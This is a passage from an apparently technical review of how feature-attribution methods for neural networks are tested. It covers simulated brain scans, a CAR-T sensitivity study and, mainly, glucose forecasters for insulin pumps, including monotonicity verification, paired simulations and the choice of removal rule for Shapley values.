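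DeepLift compares each unit's response to the actual input with its response to a reference input, then passes the differences back through the network to the inputs. It also did better than the other methods in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, which uses simulated recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers suggest that DeepLift handles saturation better, where a unit stops responding to small changes in its input. For example, a network's forecast might fall with each unit of insulin up to 5 units and then stay flat. At a dose of 8 units the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the slope attributes none of the forecast to insulin, but a comparison with a dose of zero shows that the forecast would be much higher without it.

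In the fMRI preprint, the researchers then analyzed 834 real scans from ABIDE, a collection of resting-state scans from several sites, to find the regions that best distinguished children with autism from other children. These regions lay in the default mode network, which is involved in thinking about oneself and other people, and especially in its posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus. The researchers argue that the agreement between these findings and their simulations supports the theory of a disturbed balance in autism.

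The simulations show only that the methods can find a region whose balance someone has altered. In real scans, any other difference between the groups in that region could produce the same attribution.

Other networks trained on ABIDE also point to different regions. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* also uses integrated gradients, but the most consistently important regions are in the visual cortex. The researchers chose integrated gradients with a test that needs no simulator. They removed the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and found that accuracy fell most steeply for integrated gradients. In *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, four networks all highlight functional features from the temporal cortex. *Spec-RWKV* partly agrees with the preprint, since the default mode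 network accounts for the largest share of total importance (25.3%). But six of the ten regions whose importance differs most between people with and without autism belong to the limbic network.

All these attributions could be correct, because they describe different networks trained on differently processed scans. Testing the attribution method cannot resolve this kind of disagreement.

*Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between simulated and real data. The researchers trained a model on simulated scans to infer which brain regions influence which others, then applied it to real scans. They measured accuracy only in simulation, where they knew the true connections. For the real scans, they checked whether the results fitted the known organisation of the brain's motor network, and they declined to call this validation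 against ground truth.

### Sensitivity rankings from a cell therapy model

The known answer can also be a ranking of how strongly each input affects an outcome. Global sensitivity analysis computes this ranking from a simulator by varying all its inputs at once. *Integrating Mechanistic Modeling and Machine Learning to Study CD4+/CD8+ CAR-T Cell Dynamics* (Varakunan, Stadt and Kohandel, 2025) compares these rankings with a neural network's SHAP values.

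CAR-T therapy treats some blood cancers by engineering the patient's own T cells, a type of immune cell, to recognise the tumour. The model's equations describe how the infused cells multiply, kill tumour cells and become exhausted. They distinguish CD8 cells, which do most of the killing, from CD4 cells, which help them. The cells multiply in response to antigen, the tumour protein they recognise.

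Varakunan and colleagues used two global measures of sensitivity. The partial rank correlation coefficient measures how consistently an outcome rises or falls with one parameter after allowing for the others. To compute it, one replaces all values with their ranks, then uses linear regression to predict the ranks of both the parameter and the outcome from the ranks of the other parameters. The coefficient is the correlation between the parts that the two regressions leave unexplained. It runs from −1 to +1, and its sign gives the direction of the effect, but it can miss an effect that rises and then falls. The researchers ran 300 simulations, varying each parameter within 20% of its baseline, and used the tumour burden summed over a year as the outcome.

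Sobol indices, the other measure, divide up the variance of the outcome. For an outcome Y and a parameter Xᵢ, there are two of them:

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

total-order index: STᵢ = 1 − Var( E[Y | all parameters except Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome at a given value of Xᵢ. The first-order index is the share of the variance in Y that Xᵢ explains alone, and the total-order index adds its interactions with other parameters. If Y is the product of two independent inputs that both average zero, each input has a first-order index of 0, because the average of Y is zero at every value of that input. Each has a total-order index of 1, because all the variance comes from their interaction. Varakunan and colleagues computed both indices from 1,000 parameter sets in the same ranges.

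A small example shows how Sobol indices relate to Shapley values. De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing δ-XAI*, use the model Y = 100X₁ + 50X₂ + 50X₃, in which each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the inputs are independent, the variance of Y is 10,000 + 2,500 + 2,500 = 15,000, and the Sobol indices are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. In a single case with X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 2, the Shapley values are 0, 0 and 100. X₁ is the most influential input overall, but its Shapley value is 0 here because it is at its mean. The two methods become comparable only after averaging the absolute Shapley values over many cases, which gives about 80, 40 and 40 for normally distributed inputs. The order now matches the Sobol order, but X₁'s average Shapley value is twice that of X₂, while its Sobol index is four times as large, because variance squares each effect.

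In the CAR-T model, both global measures ranked N first. N is the number of times the tumour-fighting cells double during their burst of growth. Its rank is unsurprising, because the equations contain 2ᴺ and N ranges from 4 to 12 across patients, which changes the number of cells produced by a factor of 256. The growth rate of CD8 cells and the rates at which antigen appears and is cleared also ranked high.

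The researchers then trained a network on virtual patients, with N and four other influential parameters as inputs. They added noise to each input with a standard deviation of half the parameter's range, to imitate very poor measurements. The network predicted whether each patient would have a complete response with no treatment and with each of four mixtures of CD4 and CD8 cells. A complete response meant that the tumour had fewer than a billion cells at the end of the simulation. The network's average SHAP values also ranked N first, but they ranked the other four inputs in a different order from the Sobol indices.

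Varakunan and colleagues conclude that the agreement strengthens confidence in the model's predictions. The agreement is weak evidence, since a random ordering of five inputs would put N first one time in five. The sensitivity analysis had also selected the inputs, so the comparison could not test whether SHAP would rank an unimportant parameter highly.

The differences in the lower ranks are also hard to interpret, because two correct rankings could easily differ here. The Sobol indices describe a year's tumour burden when parameters stay close to their baselines. The SHAP values describe a yes-or-no outcome for patients who differ much more, as predicted by a network that was right only 66.4% of the time. The equations themselves were right 62.3% of the time when given equally noisy inputs.

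The untreated patients offer a stricter test, which the researchers did not discuss. All five inputs act on the tumour only through the CAR-T cells, and untreated patients receive none. If they also start with none, the published equations imply that the inputs have no effect on the untreated outcome, so each should have an attribution of zero. Yet the network predicted this outcome with 66.3% accuracy, against an average of about 50% for a baseline that guesses from the overall response rate. The inputs could not have been proxies for other parameters, because the researchers sampled every parameter independently. Noise in the five inputs also reduced the equations' accuracy for untreated patients to 62.5%, though it should have had no effect. Perhaps the simulated patients did start with some T cells, or the code differs from the printed equations. Either way, someone would need to establish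 the correct attributions before using this condition to judge SHAP.

### A material with a known derivative

Sometimes a formula gives the exact answer. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025), in *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, trained a network on noise-free data to predict the stress σ in an elastic solid from its stretch λ, the ratio of its current length to its original length:

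σ = 2(C₁ + C₂/λ)(λ − λ⁻²)

They report a correlation of 0.97 between the attributions and the material's stiffness, which is the derivative of this formula. The correlation is 0.93 for a second network, trained on a model of metal that deforms permanently.

The first result does not hold up well, because stiffness falls as the stretch increases. Stiffness is the derivative of stress with respect to stretch, 2C₁(1 + 2λ⁻³) + 6C₂λ⁻⁴. With the constants that Pati and Mallikarjunaiah extracted from their network (0.329 and 0.0923), it drops from about 2.5 at λ = 1 to 1.1 at λ = 1.6. Yet they describe attributions that rise over this range and treat the rise as a match with stiffness. For a network with a single input, the integrated gradients attribution equals the prediction minus the prediction for the reference input. The reference here is the unstretched solid, whose stress is zero, so the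 attribution is the predicted stress, and any accurate network would have produced the same curve.

### When the network finds another route

The main objection to these tests is that they examine the attribution method and a trained network together, and the network may solve the task in a way the researchers did not intend. Altering one region of a simulated brain also changes activity in connected regions, so a network could recognise altered brains from one of those regions instead. A correct attribution would then highlight that region, and the test would count it as a failure.

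The amount of training data can matter as well. SUSTech's *AI-based surrogate brain enables non-invasive effective connectivity mapping* describes a method that infers connections between brain regions by perturbing the inputs of a trained network. On simulated scans, its results were stable, particularly with enough data. If a method of this kind performs badly after training on a short recording, the network may not have learned the connections.

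Good results on simulated data may also not carry over to patients. Varakunan and colleagues sampled their parameters independently, whereas insulin doses in real records depend on meals and glucose. An attribution method that works well with independent inputs could still give insulin the wrong sign in such records.

Researchers can deal with the first problem by setting the network's weights by hand instead of training it. For example, a forecaster might compute 120 + 3 × carbohydrate − 20 × insulin, with background data that average 40 grams of carbohydrate and 4 units of insulin. For a meal of 60 grams with 6 units, Shapley values with marginal removal should be +60 for carbohydrate and −40 for insulin. If the software returns anything else, the error cannot come from the network. The researchers do have to choose the removal rule before the test.

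De Carlo and colleagues ran a similar test with their linear model. They added a fourth input that the model does not use but that has a correlation of 0.99 with X₁, and set the other three inputs to 0.1. The unused input correctly received a Shapley value of zero. But X₃ received a negative Shapley value and ranked below X₂, although both inputs have the same coefficient and were set to the same value.

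The background data may explain this error. With marginal removal, the Shapley value of X₃ is 50 × (0.1 − its background average). That is +5 if the average is zero, but −2.5 if the average is 0.15. With 100 background rows, an average above 0.1 occurs about one time in six. In an ordinary trained network, this error would probably go unnoticed, since nobody would know that the two inputs should have equal values.

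Tests with known weights show whether the method works on a simple model, but they do not address the worry about patient data. That requires simulating patients with realistic habits. These virtual patients can take insulin with their meals, misjudge the carbohydrate, forget to log snacks and wear a simulated pump. Namazi and Shakeri's pump simulations already reproduce the misleading correlation between insulin and higher later glucose.

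Researchers could then vary the simulated habits. In the earlier example, the person always matches insulin to carbohydrate, so a false model in which insulin raises glucose fits as well as the true one. After a single correction bolus without food, their predictions differ by 30 mg/dL per unit. Training the same network on simulated records with increasing numbers of these boluses would show how many it needs before it learns that insulin lowers glucose, and whether the attributions change at the same point.

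Siegel and colleagues instead use brain scans from real people, which keeps the complexity of real data. Their networks predict a quantity whose location in the brain is known. In one example, that quantity is a corrected measure of the area of the orbital gyrus, a fold at the front of the brain. SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, consistently highlighted that fold. A similar test for glucose could add the effect of an invented drug to real records, with a response curve that the researchers choose, and check whether the attributions reproduce that curve.

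Simulating realistic habits brings back some of the ambiguity that simulation was supposed to remove. If insulin gets a positive attribution after training on such records, the network may have learned that insulin raises glucose, or the attribution method may have mishandled two inputs that usually occur together. A simulator can show that the sign is wrong for the virtual patient, but not which explanation is correct. To find out, one has to change the insulin dose given to the network and see whether its glucose forecast rises or falls.

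## The case for changing the input and checking the predicted response

Researchers can also test a network without attributions by changing the insulin dose and checking the glucose forecast. If raising the dose alone makes the forecast rise, the network has the direction of insulin's effect wrong, whatever its SHAP values are. Researchers who favour this test consider attributions unnecessary because they summarise behaviour that can be observed directly.

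Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) support this view mathematically in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, such as neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. SHAP and integrated gradients are both such methods. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the full change in the prediction, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of those for each model.

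A forecaster with a single input shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts 200 mg/dL with no insulin and 150 mg/dL with 5 units. With zero insulin as the reference, a complete method must give insulin an attribution of −50 at 5 units, whether the forecaster predicts 140 or 160 at 6 units. Anyone deciding whether to add a sixth unit needs to know which it predicts, and can find out by running it once at 6 units. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once a task is clearly defined, running the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods. Their theorem concerns what can go wrong, so it does not establish how often SHAP misleads people about glucose forecasters.

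*Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild* (2020) describes an early test of this kind, which combined the same recorded history with different invented schedules of meals and insulin and compared the forecasts. An LSTM network predicted a rise shortly after a meal, but its forecasts were similar with and without a bolus. A simulator with fixed parameters responded too strongly to insulin, and its predicted glucose fell to zero within three to four hours even on basal insulin alone. Forecasts from the paper's own model, DTD-Sim, moved in the right direction for both meals and insulin.

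### Verifying a network over a range of inputs

Testing a few schedules cannot rule out a wrong response to some other schedule. This matters for an automated pump because it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered and, outside research, cannot deliver glucagon to raise glucose. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) therefore looked for a proof that covers every input within stated limits.

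The property they wanted to prove is monotonicity: all else equal, more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose. For a network F, an insulin input xⱼ and any increase s between 0 and δ, this means

F(x₁, …, xⱼ + s, …, xₙ) ≤ F(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ)

for every permitted combination of inputs. They set δ to 0.1 units, slightly more than a pump usually delivers as basal insulin in five minutes. They used a small increase rather than a slope because the output of these networks has kinks, where the slope is undefined.

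They trained three small networks on clinical-trial records from people aged 11 to 57. Each network takes the past half hour of glucose and insulin, seven values of each, and predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead. None receives carbohydrate data, because meal records are often unreliable. M1 has two layers of eight units. M2 processes glucose and insulin in separate units before combining them, which resembles the way physiological models first calculate insulin on board. M3 has the same layout as M2 but restricts the signs of its weights.

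| Model | Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% of the true value | Can more insulin raise the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| M2 | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| M3 | 46 | 61% | No |
| Repeating the last reading | 56 | 58% | No, it ignores insulin |

Kushner and colleagues check a network by comparing two identical copies of it. Both copies receive the same inputs, except that one insulin value is up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. They then subtract the first copy's forecast from the second's. If the largest possible difference is zero or less, extra insulin at that time step can never raise the forecast. They repeat the check for each of the seven insulin inputs.

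Finding the largest z is difficult because each of the network's hidden units outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). If one knew which units were on, z would be a linear function of the inputs and easy to maximise. Mixed-integer programming represents each unit's state with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Two copies of M1 have 32 hidden units, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, on-off patterns. The solver avoids trying them all by discarding groups of patterns once it can show that none of them could give a larger z than the largest found so far.

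The resulting range is guaranteed to contain every possible z, though it may be wider than necessary. If its upper end is zero or less, this proves that z is never positive. If the upper end is positive, a specific example is needed to show that z can be positive, and the solver can also supply one. Kushner and colleagues limited glucose to 40–400 mg/dL and its change to 25 mg/dL in five minutes. The insulin value under test could range from 0 to 5 units, and the other six insulin values could be at most 0.1 units each.

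M1 and M2 both failed. In M2, an extra 0.1 units of insulin given 15 minutes before the forecast could raise predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL, or 250 mg/dL per unit. Raising the maximum dose from 5 to 10 units did not change the worst cases, so small doses were enough to produce them.

M3 passed because its design rules out a violation. The weights from insulin to the first layer cannot be positive, and the later weights on the same paths cannot be negative. During training, the program resets to zero any weight that takes the wrong sign. For example, a hidden unit might output 3 − 2 × insulin, or zero if that is negative, and feed into the forecast with a weight of 10. It would then add 30 mg/dL to the forecast with no insulin, 10 with one unit of insulin and nothing from 1.5 units upwards.

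This guarantee hardly reduced accuracy, but it covers only the direction of the response. In the example, insulin beyond 1.5 units has no effect, and a network whose insulin weights were all zero would also satisfy it. M3 responded less strongly to insulin than M1 and M2 did.

### From an unrealistic example to recorded glucose

The solver's first example of a violation was unconvincing. It had glucose readings of 176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77 mg/dL, with almost no insulin. When the insulin 15 minutes before the forecast rose from 0.09 to 0.2 units, M2's glucose forecast rose from 287 to 313 mg/dL. Kushner and colleagues acknowledge that patients seldom produce such a trace, and that simple limits on the inputs do not capture which traces are realistic.

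They therefore repeated the analysis on 10,800 glucose traces from the trial, letting the solver choose only the insulin. The worst violations were nearly as large as before. In one trace, glucose fell from 81 to 43 mg/dL in half an hour. For that trace, raising one insulin value from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised M2's forecast from 181.4 to 207.7 mg/dL. A pump program that relied on this forecast could give insulin to someone whose glucose was already dangerously low.

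Even this trace is unusual. The last reading drops from 72 to 43 mg/dL in five minutes, which is more than the first analysis allowed and might be a sensor fault. The insulin values also came from the solver rather than the patient. But sensors do produce odd readings, and a pump has to handle them.

Kushner and colleagues also repeated the check within separate glucose ranges. They found smaller violations between 180 and 300 mg/dL and much larger ones at normal and low glucose, where a wrong dose would do the most harm. They suggest two reasons. First, high readings made up 48% of the training data and low readings only 6%. Second, people with high glucose often take a correction bolus without food, so the fall that follows shows insulin's real effect.

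### Paired simulations under a pump controller

Kushner and colleagues could test the direction of a response without a simulator, but testing its size requires knowing the true response. Namazi and Shakeri obtained the true response from paired simulations in UVA/Padova. They simulated 100 virtual adults for 15 days under a version of Control-IQ, a commercial algorithm that adjusts a pump's insulin delivery using CGM readings. They used 70 for training, 10 for choosing settings and 20 for testing.

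They picked four moments on the last day for each test patient and reran the next four hours with different insulin delivery, which gave 80 episodes. They kept the patient, the earlier history, the later meals and the random numbers the same, and fixed the insulin plan in advance. Otherwise, the controller would have reduced its own delivery in response to the extra insulin and hidden part of the effect.

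For basal insulin, they multiplied the controller's planned delivery by eight factors from 0 to 4. For boluses, they added between 0 and 3 times the patient's average bolus in 13 steps. Each forecaster received the glucose history with the original insulin plan, then with the changed one. The difference between its two forecasts is its predicted effect, which Namazi and Shakeri compared with the simulated effect in three ways:

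- Effect error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and simulated effects.
- Sign agreement is the percentage of changes for which both effects have the same direction.
- Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which compares how the forecaster and the simulator order the plans by final glucose. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed.

If extra insulin lowers simulated glucose by 40 mg/dL but a forecaster predicts a rise of 30 mg/dL, the forecaster's effect error is 70 mg/dL. A forecaster that ignored the insulin would have an error of 40 mg/dL.

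The table gives the results at the end of the four hours. ARIMAX is a linear formula that uses recent glucose and four hours of insulin. The other models, except DLinear, are neural networks. Glimmer* is PatchMLP trained with a different error measure.

| Forecaster | Basal effect error (mg/dL) | Basal sign agreement | Basal rank agreement | Bolus effect error (mg/dL) | Bolus sign agreement | Bolus rank agreement |
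|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 141.3 | 4.7% | −0.84 | 25.7 | 85.7% | 0.67 |
| DLinear | 52.1 | – | – | 37.0 | – | – |
| GRU | 86.7 | 9.5% | −0.72 | 29.9 | 76.2% | 0.49 |
| iTransformer | 98.1 | 6.1% | −0.77 | 38.1 | 47.8% | −0.08 |
| PatchMLP | 100.3 | 5.9% | −0.77 | 31.1 | 76.4% | 0.44 |
| AttenGluco | 97.8 | 5.5% | −0.83 | 38.8 | 61.7% | 0.12 |
| Glimmer* | 99.8 | 5.6% | −0.79 | 31.4 | 73.4% | 0.43 |

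DLinear cannot respond to insulin, so it has no sign or rank agreement, and its effect error is the typical size of the true effect, about 52 mg/dL for the basal changes and 37 mg/dL for the boluses. Every other forecaster had a larger basal error than DLinear and got the direction wrong more than 90% of the time. ARIMAX, which has only 98 input coefficients, also failed, so the problem is not specific to deep networks.

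The bolus results look much better, but only after four hours. At the earlier times Namazi and Shakeri report, most forecasters reversed the effect of a bolus too. The second column below is DLinear's effect error, used as a measure of the true effect.

| Time after the added bolus | Typical simulated effect (mg/dL) | Sign agreement across the other six forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.0 | 7–26% |
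| 60 minutes | 8.6 | 8–25% |
| 120 minutes | 27.4 | 13–46% |
| 240 minutes | 37.0 | 48–86% |

Even the low early percentages may overstate the forecasters' accuracy. One of the 13 bolus changes adds no insulin, so a forecaster can score 7.7% by matching its zero effect without predicting anything. At 30 minutes, PatchMLP scored 7.6% and Glimmer* 7.7%, so they probably had the wrong sign for almost every change that did add insulin.

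The wrong signs matter even at 30 minutes, because many of the predicted effects were large when the true ones were small. ARIMAX had an effect error of 64 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 92 mg/dL at 60. AttenGluco had the smallest errors of the six models, at 7 and 16 mg/dL. The wrong signs resemble what Emerson and colleagues found with SHAP on real records, where insulin appeared to raise glucose shortly after the dose.

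### How a controller reverses the association

A pump controller gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, and glucose often stays fairly high for a while. Suppose that without insulin someone's glucose would reach 130 mg/dL one evening and 230 the next. The controller gives 0.5 units the first evening and 2 units the second. Each unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL, so glucose reaches 120 and 190. In the records, glucose is 70 mg/dL higher on the evening with 1.5 more units of insulin, or about 47 mg/dL higher per extra unit, although the insulin lowered glucose both times.

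Namazi and Shakeri's correlations between insulin and later glucose already showed this reversal, and the slopes add its size:

| Insulin | Correlation with later glucose, ordinary episodes | Correlation, changed insulin | Slope, ordinary episodes (mg/dL per unit) | Slope, changed insulin (mg/dL per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal | +0.451 | −0.931 | +65.5 | −11.5 |
| Bolus | +0.458 | −0.904 | +7.5 | −3.3 |

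The correlations are similar for basal insulin and boluses, but the misleading slope is nearly six times as steep as the true one for basal insulin and just over twice as steep for boluses. Namazi and Shakeri suggest that this difference may be why the forecasters did worse on basal insulin. They add that the associations do not prove that there is a single cause, or that any of these designs is unable to learn the right effect.

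Two features of the set-up probably made the reversal worse. In the simulations, the forecasters' inputs included glucose, basal insulin and boluses but not carbohydrate, so a bolus was often the only sign of a meal. The inputs also included the insulin plan for the four hours being forecast. In training, the controller had set that plan in response to glucose during those same hours, so a high basal rate late in the plan tended to mean that glucose would be high.

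Predicting higher glucose from more insulin works well under these conditions, as long as the controller keeps setting the insulin doses. It fails when dosing software changes the planned doses. Adding carbohydrate as an input might correct some of the bolus errors, but the controller would still adjust basal insulin in response to glucose.

### Choosing a dose from the forecasts

Namazi and Shakeri also tested whether the forecasters could pick a good insulin plan. They scored each plan by the average of 10 × f(g)² over the four hours, where g is glucose in mg/dL and

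f(g) = 1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381)

The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions. It is about 7.7 for readings of 70 and 180, and about 22 for readings of 50 and 250. Each forecaster's plan was the one with the lowest predicted score. The forecaster's regret is the simulated score of that plan minus the simulated score of the best plan.

| Choice | Basal: best plan chosen | Basal regret | Bolus: best plan chosen | Bolus regret |
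|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single choice for all episodes | 47.5% | 0.79 | 47.5% | 1.15 |
| Original Control-IQ plan | 7.5% | 3.04 | 3.8% | 3.90 |
| ARIMAX | 3.8% | 4.94 | 6.3% | 3.85 |
| DLinear | 7.5% | 5.03 | 6.3% | 3.90 |
| GRU | 6.3% | 4.68 | 8.8% | 3.06 |
| iTransformer | 7.5% | 4.59 | 11.3% | 3.66 |
| PatchMLP | 11.3% | 4.72 | 30.0% | 1.88 |
| AttenGluco | 7.5% | 4.48 | 13.8% | 1.96 |
| Glimmer* | 5.0% | 4.75 | 31.3% | 1.72 |

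For basal insulin, choosing the dose with any of the forecasters did worse than leaving the controller's plan unchanged. In 38 of the 80 episodes, the best option was the largest dose, four times the planned basal rate. ARIMAX stopped basal delivery in 36 of those 38 because its reversed sign led it to the smallest dose, as in Prendin and colleagues' dosing test. DLinear stopped basal delivery in all 80 episodes because it predicted the same score for every plan, and the rule for ties picked the first plan on the list, which was zero delivery.

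ARIMAX was the best at ranking boluses by their effect after four hours, but the doses chosen from its forecasts were barely better than adding no insulin. The cost function covers the whole four hours, and ARIMAX predicted that boluses would raise glucose for at least the first two. In 67 episodes, the chosen dose was zero. A forecaster can therefore pass a response test at one time point and still be of little use for choosing doses.

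The dosing scores ignore what happens after four hours, when insulin from a large dose may still be lowering glucose. Namazi and Shakeri acknowledge that this may favour large doses, and the largest bolus was the best in 38 episodes. They repeated the comparison with both the basal factor and the added bolus capped at 2. The forecasters still chose badly, with regrets of about 3.0 to 3.5 for basal insulin and 1.4 to 3.1 for boluses, compared with 0.22 and 0.84 for the best single choice. The cap removes the most extreme doses but leaves the four-hour limit in place, so the comparison is better evidence about the forecasters than about how much insulin anyone should take.

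### Response tests on real records

Researchers can run the same kind of test on real patients' records, but they know only which direction the forecast should move. Zhang and colleagues tested a network trained on records from 25 people. When glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, they added 0.5 to 2 units of insulin and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed the same. When glucose was 80 mg/dL or lower, they added carbohydrate and counted how often the forecast rose or stayed the same. The median rates were 85% for insulin and 100% for carbohydrate.

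They changed each dose together with the estimate of active insulin calculated from it. This matters for any network that receives both, because a new dose paired with the old estimate would describe an impossible situation.

The 85% is lower than one might expect, given that training rewarded the network for agreeing with an equation in which insulin can't raise glucose. The rate also counts unchanged forecasts as correct, so DLinear would score 100%. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of the responses.

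*Interventional Flow Matching* describes a training penalty that also discourages a network from ignoring insulin. The training program calculates the forecast's response to one unit of insulin or 25 grams of carbohydrate and penalizes any response outside a permitted range. If the range for insulin were −40 to −5 mg/dL, a response of +10 would incur a penalty of 15, and no response a penalty of 5. The program applies the penalty at each time step separately, because a later fall could otherwise cancel out an early rise. Unlike the sign limits in M3, a penalty does not guarantee the right direction for inputs outside the training data.

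Real records also contain some indirect evidence about responses to insulin. Namazi and Shakeri tested eight forecasters on four clinical trials, with alarms set to give about two false warnings a day. The forecasters gave at least 15 minutes' warning for 49.5% of low-glucose events soon after a bolus, compared with 67.6% of other low-glucose events. They may have underestimated insulin's effect, but glucose may also fall faster after a bolus, leaving less time for a warning.

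### What a response test can miss

Defenders of attributions can reply that a response test covers only the changes someone thought to try. Attributions cover every input and every time step on real records, so they can reveal a fault nobody was looking for. Emerson and colleagues found that carbohydrate lowered their network's forecast 95 minutes after a meal. A researcher who changed only the most recent meal would have missed this. The four-hour bolus results likewise don't show the reversed effects in the first hour.

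Changing the inputs can also give broad coverage without attributions. Emerson and colleagues' network had up to 432 inputs, so changing each one separately takes at most 432 extra runs per record. Testing combinations takes far more, since 432 inputs form 93,096 pairs and each input in a pair can be changed by different amounts. Kushner and colleagues can cover every dose within their limits, but only for one insulin input at a time and in networks with 16 hidden units.

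Many inputs also have no known correct response. For example, there is no general physiological rule for how a forecast should change if the clock is an hour later. A large attribution for the time of day could still alert a researcher that a network relies heavily on daily routine, and the researcher could then test it with unusual mealtimes.

Attributions are also useful when a patient whose alarm has gone off wants to know which recorded inputs led to the warning. Changing the insulin input shows only how the forecast would differ with another dose.

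A response test can also give a misleading result if the changed input is unlike anything in the training data, such as four times the usual basal rate for four hours. Attribution methods have a similar problem when they replace some inputs and keep others.

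## How to remove an input when insulin and meals go together

Because people take insulin with food, attributions can mislead in two ways. The network may learn the wrong roles for insulin and carbohydrate, which better training data can correct. Or the network may learn the right roles but the attributions may not reflect them, because the attribution method has to estimate what the network would predict given the meal but not the insulin. This second error depends on the rule for removing an input, and researchers have disagreed about that rule since at least 2019.

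### Two networks that agree on every recorded meal

Suppose C grams of carbohydrate and I units of insulin change someone's glucose by 4C − 40I mg/dL, and the person always takes one unit for every 15 grams. The average meal is 30 grams with 2 units, which raises glucose by 120 − 80 = 40 mg/dL. We want to explain the forecast for a meal of 60 grams with 4 units, which raises glucose by 240 − 160 = 80 mg/dL. If the average meal is the baseline, the attributions for carbohydrate and insulin have to add up to 80 − 40 = 40 mg/dL.

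The correct network has learned 4C − 40I. The reversed network has learned 20I, so it ignores food and its forecast rises with insulin. Both predict +80 for 60 grams with 4 units, and they match at every other meal the person eats, because their formulas differ by 4(C − 15I), which is zero whenever the person keeps to the usual ratio. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that adding a quantity to a model leaves its predictions on the data unchanged if that quantity is zero throughout the data.

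### Four rules for removing an input

A Shapley value needs a prediction for every set S of known inputs. Let f be the network, x_S the values of the known inputs and X_R the inputs to be removed. Four rules are in use:

- **Marginal removal:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]. The removed inputs take values from the background data, whatever the known inputs are.
- **Conditional removal:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]. The removed inputs take values only from cases that match the known inputs.
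- **Fixed-baseline removal:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). The removed inputs take their values from one chosen reference input, b.
- **Causal removal:** v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]. The "do" means that someone sets the known inputs to these values, and the removed inputs then take whatever values would follow in the real world.

Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the set of input combinations that actually occur.

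The table gives the predicted change in glucose, in mg/dL, under the first two rules.

| Known inputs | Correct network, marginal | Correct network, conditional | Reversed network, marginal | Reversed network, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Meal only (60 g) | 160 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Insulin only (4 units) | −40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Both | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In the second row, marginal removal pairs the 60-gram meal with the average dose of 2 units, so the correct network predicts 240 − 80 = 160. Conditional removal pairs it with 4 units, the dose this person always takes with 60 grams, so the network predicts 240 − 160 = 80.

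For the correct network, averaging over the two orders gives +120 for carbohydrate and −80 for insulin under marginal removal, but +20 for each under conditional removal. Anyone who read the conditional +20 as the effect of insulin would wrongly reject this network. Conditional removal also gives the reversed network +20 for each input, so it cannot distinguish the two networks. Their attributions differ under marginal removal, where the reversed network gets 0 for carbohydrate and +40 for insulin.

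But marginal removal separates the networks only by evaluating them on meals the person never has, such as 60 grams with 2 units. For that meal, the correct network predicts +160 and the reversed one +40. The training records don't favour either prediction, and a real network, which is highly nonlinear, might give a third that has little to do with its predictions for ordinary meals.

Real habits are less strict than this, which helps conditional removal somewhat. Suppose that carbohydrate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 grams, and that doses depart randomly from the usual ratio. For the same 60-gram meal, conditional removal in the correct network gives insulin an attribution of +8 if the standard deviation of these departures is 0.5 units, and −10 if it is 1 unit. The sign changes at about 0.7 units, where the correlation between carbohydrate and insulin is 0.82.

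Integrated gradients also depends on how the network behaves outside the data, though only slightly outside. The straight line from 30 grams and 2 units to 60 grams and 4 units passes only through meals with the usual ratio, but at each point the method uses the slope of the forecast when insulin alone changes slightly, and the records never show insulin changing alone. Like marginal removal, it gives +120 and −80 for the correct network and 0 and +40 for the reversed one.

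### Arguments for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal removal on causal grounds. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number entered into a program. A larger meal leads to a larger insulin dose in the world, but entering a larger meal into the program does not change the insulin entry. Because an attribution explains the program's output, they argue that it should treat the entries as separate causes of that output, however the real quantities are related.

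Their main objection to conditional removal is that it gives credit to inputs the model does not use. In their example, the model outputs its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Conditional removal gives the second input +0.25 when both are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0, while marginal removal gives it zero in both cases.

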